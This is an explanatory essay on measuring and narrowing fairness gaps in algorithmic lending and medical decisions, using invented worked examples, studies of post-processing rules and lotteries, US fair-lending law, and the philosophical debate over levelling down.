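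The outcomes of refused applicants are missing, so the gap could be anywhere from 2.40 to 3.00. Allowing for sampling error as well widens this range to about 1.9 to 3.5.

### Which measure to use

For expected utility, the difference is usually the better choice, because few utility matrices have a zero that everyone would accept. The auditor should report the difference in a unit that readers can picture, such as repaid loans per 1,000 applicants. A ratio makes sense when zero means having none of the benefit and nobody can end up below it, as with money paid out or hours of care.

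For rates, the difference shows how many people a disparity affects. A bank needs this figure to decide how much money to set aside for additional loans to group B. The ratio is more informative when a benefit or harm is rare, because the difference must then be small. If a court wrongly detains 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another, the difference of 0.01 would meet the research convention even though one group faces twice the risk. When favourable decisions are common, the ratio of refusals is usually more informative than the ratio of approvals, though an employer in New York still has to report the ratio of approvals.

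Whoever sets the test should decide, before seeing the results, which measure to use and whether to count approvals or refusals. Among creditworthy applicants, the hypothetical bank passes a four-fifths test on approvals, with a ratio of 0.89, but fails it on refusals because group B's refusal rate is twice as high. The bank also narrowly misses the research convention of a difference below 0.1, since its difference is 0.10.

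## Choosing a decision rule that narrows the gap

A bank that wants to narrow its utility gap does not need a new model. It can keep its scores and change the rule that turns them into decisions, which machine-learning researchers call post-processing. Hertweck and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues look for a better rule in much the same way:

1. List candidate rules, such as one threshold for everyone, a separate threshold for each group, or a lottery in which higher scores give better chances.
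2. Calculate the decision maker's expected utility and the utility gap under each rule.
3. Discard every rule that another rule beats, meaning that the other does at least as well on both measures and better on one.
4. Choose among the rules that remain.

The remaining rules form the Pareto front. If a bank already uses one of them, it can narrow the gap only by giving up profit. Otherwise, it can switch to a rule that does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

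### One step in the lending example

Suppose the hypothetical bank earns 10 for every repaid loan and loses 40 for every default. As before, it expects to profit only from applicants whose repayment probability is above 0.80. The table compares creditworthy applicants, with the bank's decisions in group A unchanged.

| Invented figures: rule for group B | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Bank's total profit | Average of B's repayers | Gap among repayers |
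|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 400 | 60 | 5,600 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Present threshold | 480 | 120 | 4,000 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Lower threshold | 540 | 180 | 2,200 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Approve everyone | 600 | 400 | −6,000 | 10 | 1.1 |

Approving everyone is worse than keeping the present threshold, which leaves a gap of the same size and earns 10,000 more. The remaining three rules, including the present threshold, form the Pareto front.

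With the lower threshold, the bank approves another 120 people in group B, of whom 60 repay and 60 default. The gap among repayers closes, and group B's overall average rises from 4.08 to 4.44. The bank's profit falls by 1,800. The added defaults lower the average for would-be defaulters in group B from −1.5 to −2.25, below the −2.0 average for those in group A.

Narrowing the gap becomes more expensive the further the bank goes. Approving an applicant with repayment probability p changes the bank's expected profit by 50p − 40 and the applicant's expected utility by 16p − 5. At p = 0.79, the bank loses 0.5 and the applicant gains 7.6 units. At p = 0.50, the average for the 120 people in the example, the bank loses 15 and the applicant gains 3 units. A bank that starts from its most profitable rule can therefore help some applicants at almost no cost.

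The front also depends on how good the score is. If better data let the bank identify the 60 repayers among those 120 applicants, it could close the gap and earn 4,600, more than it does now. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga and Feuerriegel, 2022) argues that the usual assumption of a trade-off between utility and fairness is often mistaken or short-sighted. *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers disagree about how large the trade-off is in practice. Part of an apparent trade-off can also be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues offer a statistical test of whether a system meets both a tolerance for disparity and a minimum utility.

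If the bank is also allowed to change its decisions in group A, some rules will close the gap by refusing more people in that group. Readers cannot detect this from profit and the gap alone, which is another reason to report each group's average utility.

### Rules that would ruin the bank

Hertweck and colleagues tried the procedure on a public dataset of German loan applications. They assumed that every loan earns 10 per cent interest and that the bank loses the whole loan if the applicant defaults. The bank can then expect to profit only from applicants whose repayment probability is above 1/1.1, or about 0.91. They compared women and men who would repay, but aimed to raise the lower of the two averages, not to make them equal.

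For each sex, Hertweck and colleagues tested 101 cut-offs on the score, each as either a lower or an upper limit. Pairing every option for women with every option for men gave 202², or 40,804, rules, of which 35 were on the front. The most profitable rule left women worse off than men. At the other end of the front, every creditworthy applicant got a loan, and both averages reached the maximum of 10. Most of the 35 rules lost the bank money, and they expect a bank using one of those to go out of business eventually. They suggest three profitable rules near the top of the front as reasonable compromises, because moving from these to the next most profitable rule would make the worse-off group much worse off for little extra profit.

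Most of the rules lose money, which is unsurprising because one default wipes out the interest on ten repaid loans of the same size. A lender that recovers part of its bad debts could afford to use more of the rules. The number of rules on a front also depends on which cut-offs the researchers try, so the share that lose money does not measure how likely a fair rule is to be unprofitable.

Along this front, the gap between women and men did not shrink steadily as the lower average rose, so someone aiming for equality might choose a different rule from someone aiming to raise that average. Hertweck and colleagues have no theory for the final choice, which they think reflects how much the people involved care about fairness and how much they mind losing profit.

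### Accuracy is a poor guide to utility

Gupta and colleagues used five datasets: simulated loan and job applications, the German credit data, loans from the lender Home Credit, and records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. They compared the average utility of whole groups.

On the German data, the rules with the best trade-offs between accuracy and true-positive parity covered only a small part of the possible trade-offs between the bank's utility and fairness to applicants. They were often worse than rules chosen directly for their utilities. This makes sense because accuracy counts a default and the refusal of a creditworthy applicant as equally bad, while the bank and the applicants do not.

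With separate rules for women and men, closing the utility gap completely reduced the bank's utility by more than a quarter from its maximum. Maximizing the worse-off group's utility reduced it by only about 2 per cent.

The second figure is probably due largely to an unusual assumption by Gupta and colleagues, who set the loss from a default at 1 per cent of the loan. On a one-year loan at 10 per cent interest, their bank would profit from anyone with a repayment probability above 0.01/0.11, or 9 per cent, compared with 91 per cent in the study by Hertweck and colleagues. Such a bank wants to lend to nearly everybody, so it gives up little profit by helping the worse-off group get loans.

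The two studies also recommend different orders for making the choices. Hertweck and colleagues want people to agree on what fairness requires before they look at the front. Gupta and colleagues would first show them the fronts for several ideas of justice, so that nobody commits to a requirement without knowing what they would have to give up. But a bank that sees that one idea of justice would cost it 2 per cent and another 25 per cent has a strong incentive to persuade itself that the cheaper one is right. It is safer to agree first on which inequalities are unjust, and to use the front only to decide how far to reduce them.

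### When a lottery helps

Besides thresholds, Gupta and colleagues tested softer rules, which approve an applicant with score s with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(s − γ))).

Here γ is the score at which the chance is one half, and β determines how steeply the chance rises. If γ is 0.80 and β is 10, the chance is 12 per cent at a score of 0.60, 48 per cent at 0.79 and 73 per cent at 0.90. If β is very large, the rule is practically an ordinary threshold.

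Choosing between two rules at random can narrow the gap. If the bank tosses a coin to decide which rule to apply, its expected profit is the average of the two rules' profits. The gap is at most the average of the two rules' gaps, and it is smaller if the rules favour opposite groups. A lottery is therefore worthwhile if the thresholds between the two rules' thresholds do worse than this average.

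When everyone faces the same threshold, choosing that threshold at random can leave a smaller gap than a fixed threshold that earns the same amount. Suppose one threshold earns 4,000 with a gap of 1.1, a much lower one earns 1,000 with a gap of 0.1, and one in between earns 2,500 with a gap of 0.9. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two also earns 2,500 on average, but the gap is at most 0.6.

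When the bank can set a separate threshold for group B, tossing a coin may waste information. In the earlier table, tossing a coin between the present threshold and approving everyone would also close the gap, because the present threshold favours group A by 1.1 units and approving everyone favours group B by the same amount. But the bank would lose 1,000 with the coin toss, whereas it earns 2,200 with the lower threshold for group B.

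Gupta and colleagues score each type of rule by the share of an ideal rectangle that its front covers. A score of 1 would mean that a single rule achieves both the best profit and the smallest gap. In each cell of the table, the first number is for thresholds and the second for lotteries. The researchers chose the rules on training data and checked them on test data.

| Dataset | Same rule for all, training | Same rule for all, test | Separate rules, training | Separate rules, test |
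|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated credit | 0.26, 0.47 | 0.26, 0.48 | 0.82, 0.87 | 0.81, 0.87 |
| Simulated hiring | 0.24, 0.47 | 0.25, 0.47 | 0.87, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.91 |
| German credit | 0.18, 0.35 | 0.29, 0.31 | 0.82, 0.91 | 0.63, 0.96 |
| Home Credit | 0.02, 0.31 | 0.01, 0.30 | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.94, 0.98 |
| Sepsis | 0.97, 1.00 | 0.16, 0.16 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.99 |

Lotteries usually help most when everyone faces the same rule, but separate thresholds for each group nearly always do better. On the German data, the benefit of a shared lottery almost disappears on the test data. The model that produced the scores classified 98 per cent of people in its training data correctly but only 72 per cent of new people, so the researchers chose rules using scores that looked far more reliable than they were.

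Lotteries narrow the gap between the groups, but at a given profit they help the worse-off group barely more than a threshold could. When the goal was to help that group instead of closing the gap, lotteries improved the score by at most 0.02 on any dataset.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that lotteries let the decision maker narrow the gap while giving up less utility when it gains much more from a good decision than it loses from a bad one. Their proof is closer to a sketch, but a simulation that varied the ratio of gain to loss supports the conclusion, and lotteries brought no benefit when the loss was at least as large as the gain. In all five main experiments the gain was far larger. For example, a successful hire was worth 50 to the employer and a bad one lost it 2.5. The hypothetical bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it has little reason to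 expect a lottery to help.

### Where corrections helped and where they did harm

Narla applied group-by-group thresholds to US farm loans using a free tool in the Fairlearn toolkit. The study's eight evaluations also covered criminal justice, law school, consumer lending, healthcare and education. It measured differences in the rates of positive predictions, not in utilities.

The result depended on how unequal the groups were to begin with. Where the initial difference was above 0.2, the correction narrowed it for 9 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Two evaluations used the same law school data, and counting these data once reduces the result to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which evaluation is kept. For two models that predict who passes the bar exam, the differences fell from 0.33 and 0.35 to 0.01 and 0.03. Where the initial difference was below 0.05, the correction widened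 it in 3 of 4 cases, but these cases come from just two lending datasets, so they are better treated as a warning than as evidence of a general law.

The five failures at high disparity may be due more to measurement problems than to the thresholds themselves. Four of them disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. In the fifth, the tool set its thresholds using the same student records used to train the model, and the difference grew from 0.24 to 0.36. When the thresholds were set using records left out of training, the difference fell to 0.01. A bank should likewise keep some past loans out of training and use them to choose its rule.

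A correction that closes the gap can also do harm. One model of loans from the US company Lending Club predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction the ratio was 0.97, but the model predicted default for about 40 per cent of borrowers in every quarter, up from less than 4 per cent. Only 20 per cent actually defaulted. A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would turn away at least ten times as many people as before, both rich and poor. As with the farm loans, part of the increase may come from how the tool sets thresholds.

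A large improvement does not have to reduce accuracy much, either. On the law school data, three models each reduced the difference by 96 or 97 per cent. Two of them lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, but the third lost only one.

### Are separate thresholds and lotteries lawful and acceptable?

Separate thresholds are often the most effective rules, but a US lender that set them by race or sex would probably break the law. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* stresses that lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic or deliberately use a neutral criterion as a proxy for one.

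Disparate-impact doctrine used to apply to lending too, which gave lenders a legal reason to narrow the gap. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The agency also restricted special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders can offer credit to people who would otherwise not get it (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. They therefore have less reason to measure the gap and fewer ways to close it.

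LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that, despite the new rule, claims based on unequal effects remain possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws are unchanged. NFHA (2026), a fair-housing group, argued in a court complaint in May that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent legal practice. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports another lawsuit, filed on 29 October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers.

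Whatever the courts decide, a refused applicant in group A could object that the bank approved someone in group B with the same score. Unless the separate thresholds correct for a bias in the scores, the bank has to argue that closing the gap justifies treating two equally promising applicants differently.

A shared lottery avoids this objection because it gives people with the same score the same chance. Gupta and colleagues note that institutions already use lotteries, for example to break ties. They want decision makers to explain when and why they leave a decision to chance, and they suggest limiting lotteries to cases where the outcome is very uncertain.

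A lottery also leaves the bank unable to tell an unlucky applicant what to improve. If people can reapply freely, someone with a 48 per cent chance in each draw has a 92 per cent chance of getting a loan within four attempts, so the bank has to make the first draw binding for a while and keep a record of it. A bank could also be running a lottery without knowing it. Narla found that the Fairlearn tool gave different results in identical runs, because it settles some cases at random and the program had not fixed the starting point of its random numbers.

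### Whose interests define bias?

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects to how researchers usually define bias and gives two examples. In the first, a university admits students by their predicted grades but sets different cut-offs for different demographic groups, because minority students are underrepresented. A white applicant complains, and an auditor finds the system biased because it does not treat people with the same predicted grades equally. In the second example, a company promotes the employees it expects to be most profitable. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees, partly because it predicts that they will have children or elderly relatives to look after. An economist finds no discrimination because the algorithm maximises profit as intended.

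Kasy argues that both experts define bias as a departure from the decision maker's own goal. On this definition, inequality is acceptable as long as it serves that goal, and a bank becomes biased if it lowers its threshold for group B. Kasy would instead ask how decisions affect people's welfare, giving more weight to those who are worse off.

A mathematical result in the same article is meant to show how close the usual fairness tests are to profit maximisation. It says that the difference between two groups' true-positive rates is at most

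R / min(w, 1 − w) × (1/q₁ + 1/q₂).

For a bank, w is the repayment probability at which a loan breaks even. q₁ is the share of all applicants who belong to group 1 and would repay, and q₂ is the same share for group 2. R is the average profit the bank misses because it cannot foresee who will repay, in units of the difference in profit between a repaid loan and a default. If R is close to zero, the two groups' true-positive rates must be almost equal. Kasy concludes that maximising profit implies fairness.

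This conclusion is too strong for a bank with imperfect scores. The hypothetical bank earns 4,000 but would earn 14,000 if it knew who would repay. Dividing the 10,000 shortfall by 2,000 applicants and then by 50 gives R = 0.10. The limit is 0.10/0.20 × (1/0.4 + 1/0.3), or about 2.9, which rules nothing out because two rates can never differ by more than 1. A bank can make as much profit as its scores allow and still refuse creditworthy people in one group far more often than in the other.

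The objection is more persuasive than this result. The egalitarian criterion partly avoids the objection because it measures what applicants gain and lose. But if an auditor compares only people who would repay, the comparison again depends on the bank's interests, because these are the customers who make the bank money. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem, though Kasy would also consider inequality within each group.

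Kasy allows for a compromise that uses a weighted sum of profit and the welfare of the people affected. The lower threshold for group B raises applicants' total utility by 360 units and reduces the bank's profit by 1,800. If every applicant's utility counts equally, the lower threshold is an improvement only if a unit of utility is worth more than 5 units of profit. Giving extra weight to group B because its members are worse off would make the lower threshold easier to justify.

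## When equality is reached by making people worse off

Lowering the threshold for group B narrows the bank's utility gap by helping people in group B. The bank could also narrow the gap by hurting people in group A. It would have to do so to make the two averages equal, because group A averages 6.72 units and group B can reach at most 6.0.

Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone. The last two rows of the table show how the bank could do it.

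| Invented figures | Group A | Group B | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 6.72 | 4.08 | 2.64 |
| Lower threshold for group B | 6.72 | 4.44 | 2.28 |
| Perfect prediction | 8.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| Refuse everyone | −0.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| Refuse 240 more creditworthy applicants in group A | 4.08 | 4.08 | 0 |

Under the last rule, the bank turns away 240 people who would have repaid. Each of them loses 11 units, and nobody in group B gains anything. If we judge only by the gap, this is the best rule in the table, and refusing everyone is better than predicting perfectly. The gap is the difference between the two groups' averages, so it shrinks by one unit whether group B's average rises by one or group A's falls by one.

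A loss to the better-off group is not always levelling down. If the bank has a fixed sum to lend and moves 100 loans from group A to creditworthy people in group B, group A's loss makes group B's gain possible. People may disagree about whether that is fair.

### Parfit's objection and Temkin's reply

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the levelling down objection its best-known form in "Equality or Priority?", a 1991 lecture. The objection is to the view that inequality is bad in itself, and not only because of its effects. If that view is right, removing an inequality is always an improvement in one respect, even when it harms some people and helps nobody. Blinding everyone who can see would then be good in one way, since it would make them equal to the blind. Parfit expected most people to find this hard to believe. Refusing the 240 applicants raises the same difficulty in a milder form.

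The objection draws on what philosophers call the person-affecting view, that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply the objection to algorithms in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They accuse the field of "strict egalitarianism by default", meaning that researchers measure only the differences between groups and so act as if equality were all that mattered, usually without having decided that it is.

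Few philosophers hold such a strict view. Larry Temkin, who thinks inequality is bad in itself, replies that equality is one value among several, so levelling down is better in one respect but can still be much worse overall. He also rejects the person-affecting view. Many people think it is bad if the wicked fare better than the good, even if this makes nobody worse off. If this injustice can matter without harming anyone, inequality might too.

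A simple formula, not Temkin's own, applies this reply to the bank. For two groups of equal size, score each rule by

W = (U_A + U_B)/2 − λ·|U_A − U_B|,

where λ is the weight on equality. Taking one unit from the better-off group lowers the average by a half and reduces the penalty by λ. Someone with λ = 0.3 will therefore oppose refusing the 240 applicants, because W would fall from 4.61 to 4.08. Someone with λ = 0.6 will favour it, because W would rise from 3.82 to 4.08. Temkin's reply thus works for egalitarians who give equality a weight below one half. It doesn't help an auditor who looks only at the gap, because the gap contains no term for welfare.

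Parfit also noted that some egalitarians object to inequality only when it results from wrongdoing. They don't need to answer the levelling-down objection. If the bank wrongs creditworthy people in group B by overlooking more of them, it should stop overlooking them. Refusing more people in group A would not undo the wrong.

### Goods whose value depends on what others have

Another reply is that some goods, which philosophers call positional, are worth less to a person the more of them other people have. Taking such a good from the better-off can help the worse-off even if they receive none of it.

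Suppose an employer has 100 jobs and a screening tool recommends 150 applicants from group A and 50 from group B. The employer picks at random from the 200, so group A can expect 75 jobs and group B 25. If the tool withdraws 100 of group A's recommendations and adds none for group B, the employer hires everyone still recommended, 50 from each group. An auditor who counts only recommendations will see this as levelling down, even though group B gets 25 more jobs than it could expect before.

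This reply is sound, but it shows only that some apparent cases of levelling down are not real ones, because the auditor has measured the wrong thing. It doesn't show that levelling down is good. It also applies to only some decisions. A cancer diagnosis is just as useful to a patient if other patients get one too. The same is true of most loans, though a mortgage is partly positional where borrowers bid for the same houses.

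### Equal treatment rates for a cancer drug

In the cancer-drug example of Baumann and colleagues, equalising decisions could harm both groups. The values, in years of healthy life, are again 0 for a cure without side effects, −0.4 for no treatment and −0.8 for serious side effects. If p is the probability of having no side effects, treatment changes a patient's expected utility by

−0.8(1 − p) − (−0.4) = 0.8p − 0.4,

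which is positive only if p is above 0.5. The hospital treats exactly these patients. Minority patients more often suffer side effects, because the drug's trials did not recruit a representative group, so the hospital treats fewer of them.

Suppose that each group has 100 patients, and that p is 0.8 for 60 patients in the majority and 30 in the minority, and 0.3 for the rest.

| Invented figures | Majority average | Minority average | Utility gap |
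|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with p above 0.5 (60 and 30) | −0.256 | −0.328 | 0.072 |
| Treat 45 in each group | −0.292 | −0.352 | 0.060 |
| Treat 30 in each group | −0.328 | −0.328 | 0 |
| Treat 60 in each group | −0.256 | −0.376 | 0.120 |

Treating 45 patients in each group achieves statistical parity, but the majority loses about 13 days of healthy life per patient and the minority about 9. This is because 15 majority patients miss a drug that would probably help them and 15 minority patients get one that will probably harm them. The utility gap also shrinks, so an auditor who measured utility instead of treatment rates would still see progress. Treating 30 in each group is pure levelling down, because it makes the majority worse off without helping the minority.

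The result depends on the utilities and on the hospital's threshold for treatment. If serious side effects counted −0.5, a patient with p = 0.3 would be slightly better off with the drug, and treating more minority patients would help them. It would also help them if cost had led the hospital to set the threshold at p = 0.7, leaving out minority patients with, say, p = 0.6. But with the original figures, no choice of whom to treat can raise the minority's average above −0.328 unless doctors learn to predict side effects better. Trials that included more minority patients might improve those predictions or lead to a safer drug.

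### Evidence from real data

Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why software tends to level down. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients will develop lung cancer, and a screening system flags 70 of the Black patients and 90 of the white ones. The hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients until the system flags 80. Lowering it further would cause more false alarms than the hospital can accept, so it closes the rest of the gap by flagging only 80 white patients. Each step narrows the gap by ten percentage points, although the first finds ten more cancers and the second misses ten more.

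A method that must equalise two groups' rates while keeping as much accuracy as possible will usually raise the lower rate and reduce the higher one. Changing a decision loses the least accuracy where the model's predictions are least certain, and both groups have such decisions. Raising only the lower rate would mean changing decisions based on more certain predictions, which would lose more accuracy.

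Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they predicted which people in a US census dataset had high incomes, and enforced three fairness metrics in turn. Each time, the software raised the lower group's rate and reduced the higher group's rate. This alone doesn't prove levelling down, since reducing the higher rate might have been necessary to raise the lower one. They therefore also tried setting a minimum rate of positive predictions for every group. Women's rate rose as high as under statistical parity, while men's rate and accuracy stayed the same, so men's loss under statistical parity had not helped women. These demonstrations used training data, so the results might be less clear for new people.

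In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) gradually tightened a fairness requirement on a model using the same census data. The model separates people with a straight boundary, and the requirement limits how closely sex may be related to a person's distance from that boundary. They measured each sex's welfare by its share of favourable predictions. Tightening the limit moves the boundary slightly. Often this changes nobody's prediction, although the model fits the data less well. At other points, the only people who cross the boundary lose a favourable prediction. Welfare therefore did not rise or fall steadily, and some stricter limits left both sexes worse off than looser ones did. Hu and Chen conclude that always preferring the "fairer" model violates the Pareto principle, which forbids choosing an option that is worse for everyone.

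This proves that the problem can arise, but it doesn't show that the problem is common. Also, the limit applies to distances from the boundary, which are only a proxy for the gap in favourable predictions. Limiting the gap directly might give different results, though the bank's figures show that it would not prevent levelling down.

The largest of these comparisons suggests that the disadvantaged group usually gains. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 32 tasks, each with one protected attribute, drawn from five datasets on income, crime, credit, banking and healthcare. It ran each of the 256 method-task combinations 20 times and counted only statistically significant changes.

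| Share of 256 combinations | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged group's rate of favourable predictions | 7.4% | 52.0% |
| Unprivileged group's rate of favourable predictions | 64.1% | 3.1% |
| Privileged group's true-positive rate | 7.4% | 50.8% |
| Unprivileged group's true-positive rate | 55.5% | 4.3% |

Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off and contrast it with levelling down, which earlier studies had found in image and language tasks. But another of their experiments suggests that the privileged group's losses were often unnecessary. They applied the best method only to the unprivileged group and left the other group's predictions unchanged. Compared with applying the method to both groups, the unprivileged group did equally well in 31 of the 32 tasks and better in the remaining one, while the privileged group got more favourable predictions in 19. Accuracy was about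 the same. If one group can keep its gains without the other's losses, the trade-off was not zero-sum, and those losses were a form of levelling down. The exception is when a decision maker has a fixed number of places or loans, because the one-sided version gave favourable predictions to about one more person in every hundred.

A favourable prediction is also not always a benefit. One of the eight methods, which adjusts predictions to equalise error rates, raised the unprivileged group's true-positive rate by 0.025 on average and its false-positive rate by 0.057. In the hypothetical bank's group B, these increases would mean 15 more loans to people who repay and about 23 more to people who default. Group B's average would rise by only 0.05 units, but it would fall by 0.29 if a default counted as −20 instead of −5.

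More recent work confirms that the method matters. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared several methods on four prediction tasks with US census data. Setting separate thresholds to achieve equalised odds reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Tomar calls this levelling down, and explains that no group can then have better error rates than the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict. However, when these thresholds narrowed a gap, accuracy stayed within one point of the ordinary model's in only 1.7 per cent of cases. An auditor who insisted on that limit would have rejected nearly all these cases, so the 13.3-point drop describes what happens when nobody checks the method's effect on accuracy.

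Levelling down can also happen in deployed systems. Under a settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta adjusts who sees housing advertisements so that the mix of viewers matches the eligible audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes a test with 36 pairs of identical advertisements, one with the adjustment and one without. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the adjustment reduced the mismatch from above 10 per cent to below it. But it also made each showing more expensive, so the same budget bought fewer showings. The settlement sets no minimum for the total number of showings, so Meta can comply even if no group sees more housing advertisements than before.

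### Other patterns of justice

An auditor can avoid rewarding levelling down by choosing a different pattern of justice. Suppose the bank has four options and can afford only one. The new data source in the last row mainly covers group A, but it also helps the bank recognise 20 more creditworthy people in group B.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 6.72 | 4.08 | 2.64 |
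| Lower threshold for group B | 6.72 | 4.44 | 2.28 |
| The same, but refuse about 207 more creditworthy people in group A | 4.44 | 4.44 | 0 |
| New data source | 7.60 | 4.30 | 3.30 |

U_low is the average utility of the worse-off group, and U_high is that of the better-off group. The formulas for maximin, prioritarianism and sufficientarianism come from Baumann and colleagues. None of them includes an option's cost to the bank.

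| Pattern | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | Minimise U_high − U_low | Lower threshold with extra refusals in group A |
| Maximin | Maximise U_low | Lower threshold, with or without the extra refusals |
| Prioritarianism | Maximise k·U_low + U_high, with k > 1 | New data source if k is below about 6.3, otherwise lower threshold |
| Sufficientarianism | U_low ≥ t | Any option if t = 4; either option with the lower threshold if t = 4.4; none if t = 5 |
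| Equality with a floor | Minimise U_high − U_low, with no group below its present average | Lower threshold |

**Maximin** is the idea behind Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities that benefit the worst-off. It never harms the worse-off group for the sake of equality, but it gives no weight to the better-off group. The extra refusals in group A leave group B at 4.44, so maximin provides no reason to avoid them. A tie-breaking rule in favour of the better-off group solves this problem. Maximin also allows gaps of any size, which is a harder problem. It ranks averages of 4.45 and 100 above averages of 4.44 and 6.72, and it rules out the new data source, which would give group A 0.88 units more, because group B would get 0.14 less than with the lower threshold. Rawls proposed the principle for the basic institutions of a society, whose worst-off members have a strong claim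 to priority, but the group that gains less from one bank's decisions may be quite well off in other ways.

**Prioritarianism**, which Parfit contrasted with egalitarianism, gives more weight to benefits for the worse-off without ignoring everyone else. It never favours levelling down, because each group's average utility counts positively. The difficulty is choosing k, the relative weight given to the worse-off group. Someone who thinks a unit of utility for group B is worth five for group A will choose the new data source, while someone who thinks it is worth seven will lower the threshold.

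The formula also shows that Parfit and Temkin need not disagree about what the bank should do. With two groups of equal size and λ below one half, the score W from Temkin's reply ranks every option exactly as this formula does with

k = (1 + 2λ)/(1 − 2λ).

For example, λ = 0.3 corresponds to k = 4. They would still disagree about whether levelling down is good in one respect, but the bank does not need to settle that question.

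For Parfit, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. The formula of Baumann and colleagues instead gives extra weight to whichever group has less, even if both are thriving. If group B has less, the formula also gives a prosperous member of group B priority over a desperate member of group A.

**Sufficientarianism** depends entirely on the threshold t, and nothing in the bank's data determines whether t should be 4, 4.4 or 5. It permits levelling down above the threshold and does not identify the least bad of several options that fall below it. A group's average can also meet the threshold when some members do not have enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a similar minimum rate for each group, such as the share of cancers that a screening system must find. A minimum is easier to justify in cancer screening because doctors know what happens to patients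 whose cancer they miss. Mittelstadt and colleagues still want people to discuss and set each minimum locally.

**Equality with a floor** is the most direct answer to the objection. Baumann and colleagues suggest requiring equality only to the extent that no group ends up worse off than it would be with no fairness requirement. The bank cannot achieve equality and respect this floor, because group A's floor of 6.72 is higher than anything group B can reach. It can only make the gap as small as the floor allows.

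The floor protects the advantages a group happens to have, including any it owes to biased records. It also allows the bank to pass up an improvement for both groups. If the only options are the present rule and the new data source, this pattern keeps the present rule, because the new data would widen the gap from 2.64 to 3.30 even though it would benefit both groups. The bank can fix this by first discarding every option that another option beats for one group without being worse for the other, and then comparing the gaps among those that remain. This eliminates the present rule and the extra refusals, but leaves a choice between the lower threshold and the new data source. It would also let the bank make group A much worse off for a tiny gain to group B, so somebody has to decide how much loss a gain can justify.

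Some researchers already test for harm this way, with accuracy instead of utility. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compare methods on seven image datasets and check whether any group's error rate rises above that of a carefully tuned ordinary model. Many specialised fairness methods did not reliably beat that model, but training on altered copies of the images consistently narrowed the gaps without reducing accuracy. *FairSelect* (2026) reports that only a minority of runs with a single method improved fairness, but some combinations of methods did so with no loss of performance. So levelling down is often avoidable, though a better model cannot remove a gap that comes from the groups' different base rates.

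### Where strict equality keeps its force

Strict equality is most convincing for positional goods and for goods that express people's standing, and votes are both. If everyone in group A has two votes and everyone in an equally large group B has one, taking away the second votes raises group B's share of the total from a third to a half. Nobody would defend the old system because it gave out more votes. Similarly, an employer who stops requiring a degree from a college that admitted only men removes an advantage that kept women out.

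When levelling down affects people's social standing, the reason for it matters as much as the result. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast two American cases. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the closures in 1971. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Both governments treated everyone equally by withdrawing a service from all. But Jackson closed its pools to avoid sharing them with Black residents, while Benton County refused to keep offering some couples a status it denied to others. The county also meant its suspension to be temporary, as part of an effort to extend marriage to everyone.

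Mittelstadt and colleagues think developers could use levelling down in a similar way, by making a model worse for the advantaged group until its owner improves it for everybody. This is hard to defend in medicine, where it would mean deliberately missing cancers. Delaying the model's release would put similar pressure on the owner without misdiagnosing anyone, although patients would have to wait for whatever benefit the model offers.

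Making some people worse off can be easier to justify when it spreads a burden equally. In Binns's airport example, officials who search group B more often could equalise the rates by searching group A more. This makes people in group A worse off and gives group B no direct benefit. But it ends a practice that marks one group as suspect, and it gives everyone a reason to ask whether the searches are worthwhile.

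Loans and medical treatment are different, because people need them for what they do. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept parity metrics as a warning that a system may be harming a group, but object to using them to choose which system to deploy. An auditor who finds a gap of 2.64 at the bank should ask why the bank overlooks twice as large a share of creditworthy people in group B as in group A. The auditor has no reason to recommend that the bank refuse 240 more creditworthy people in group A.
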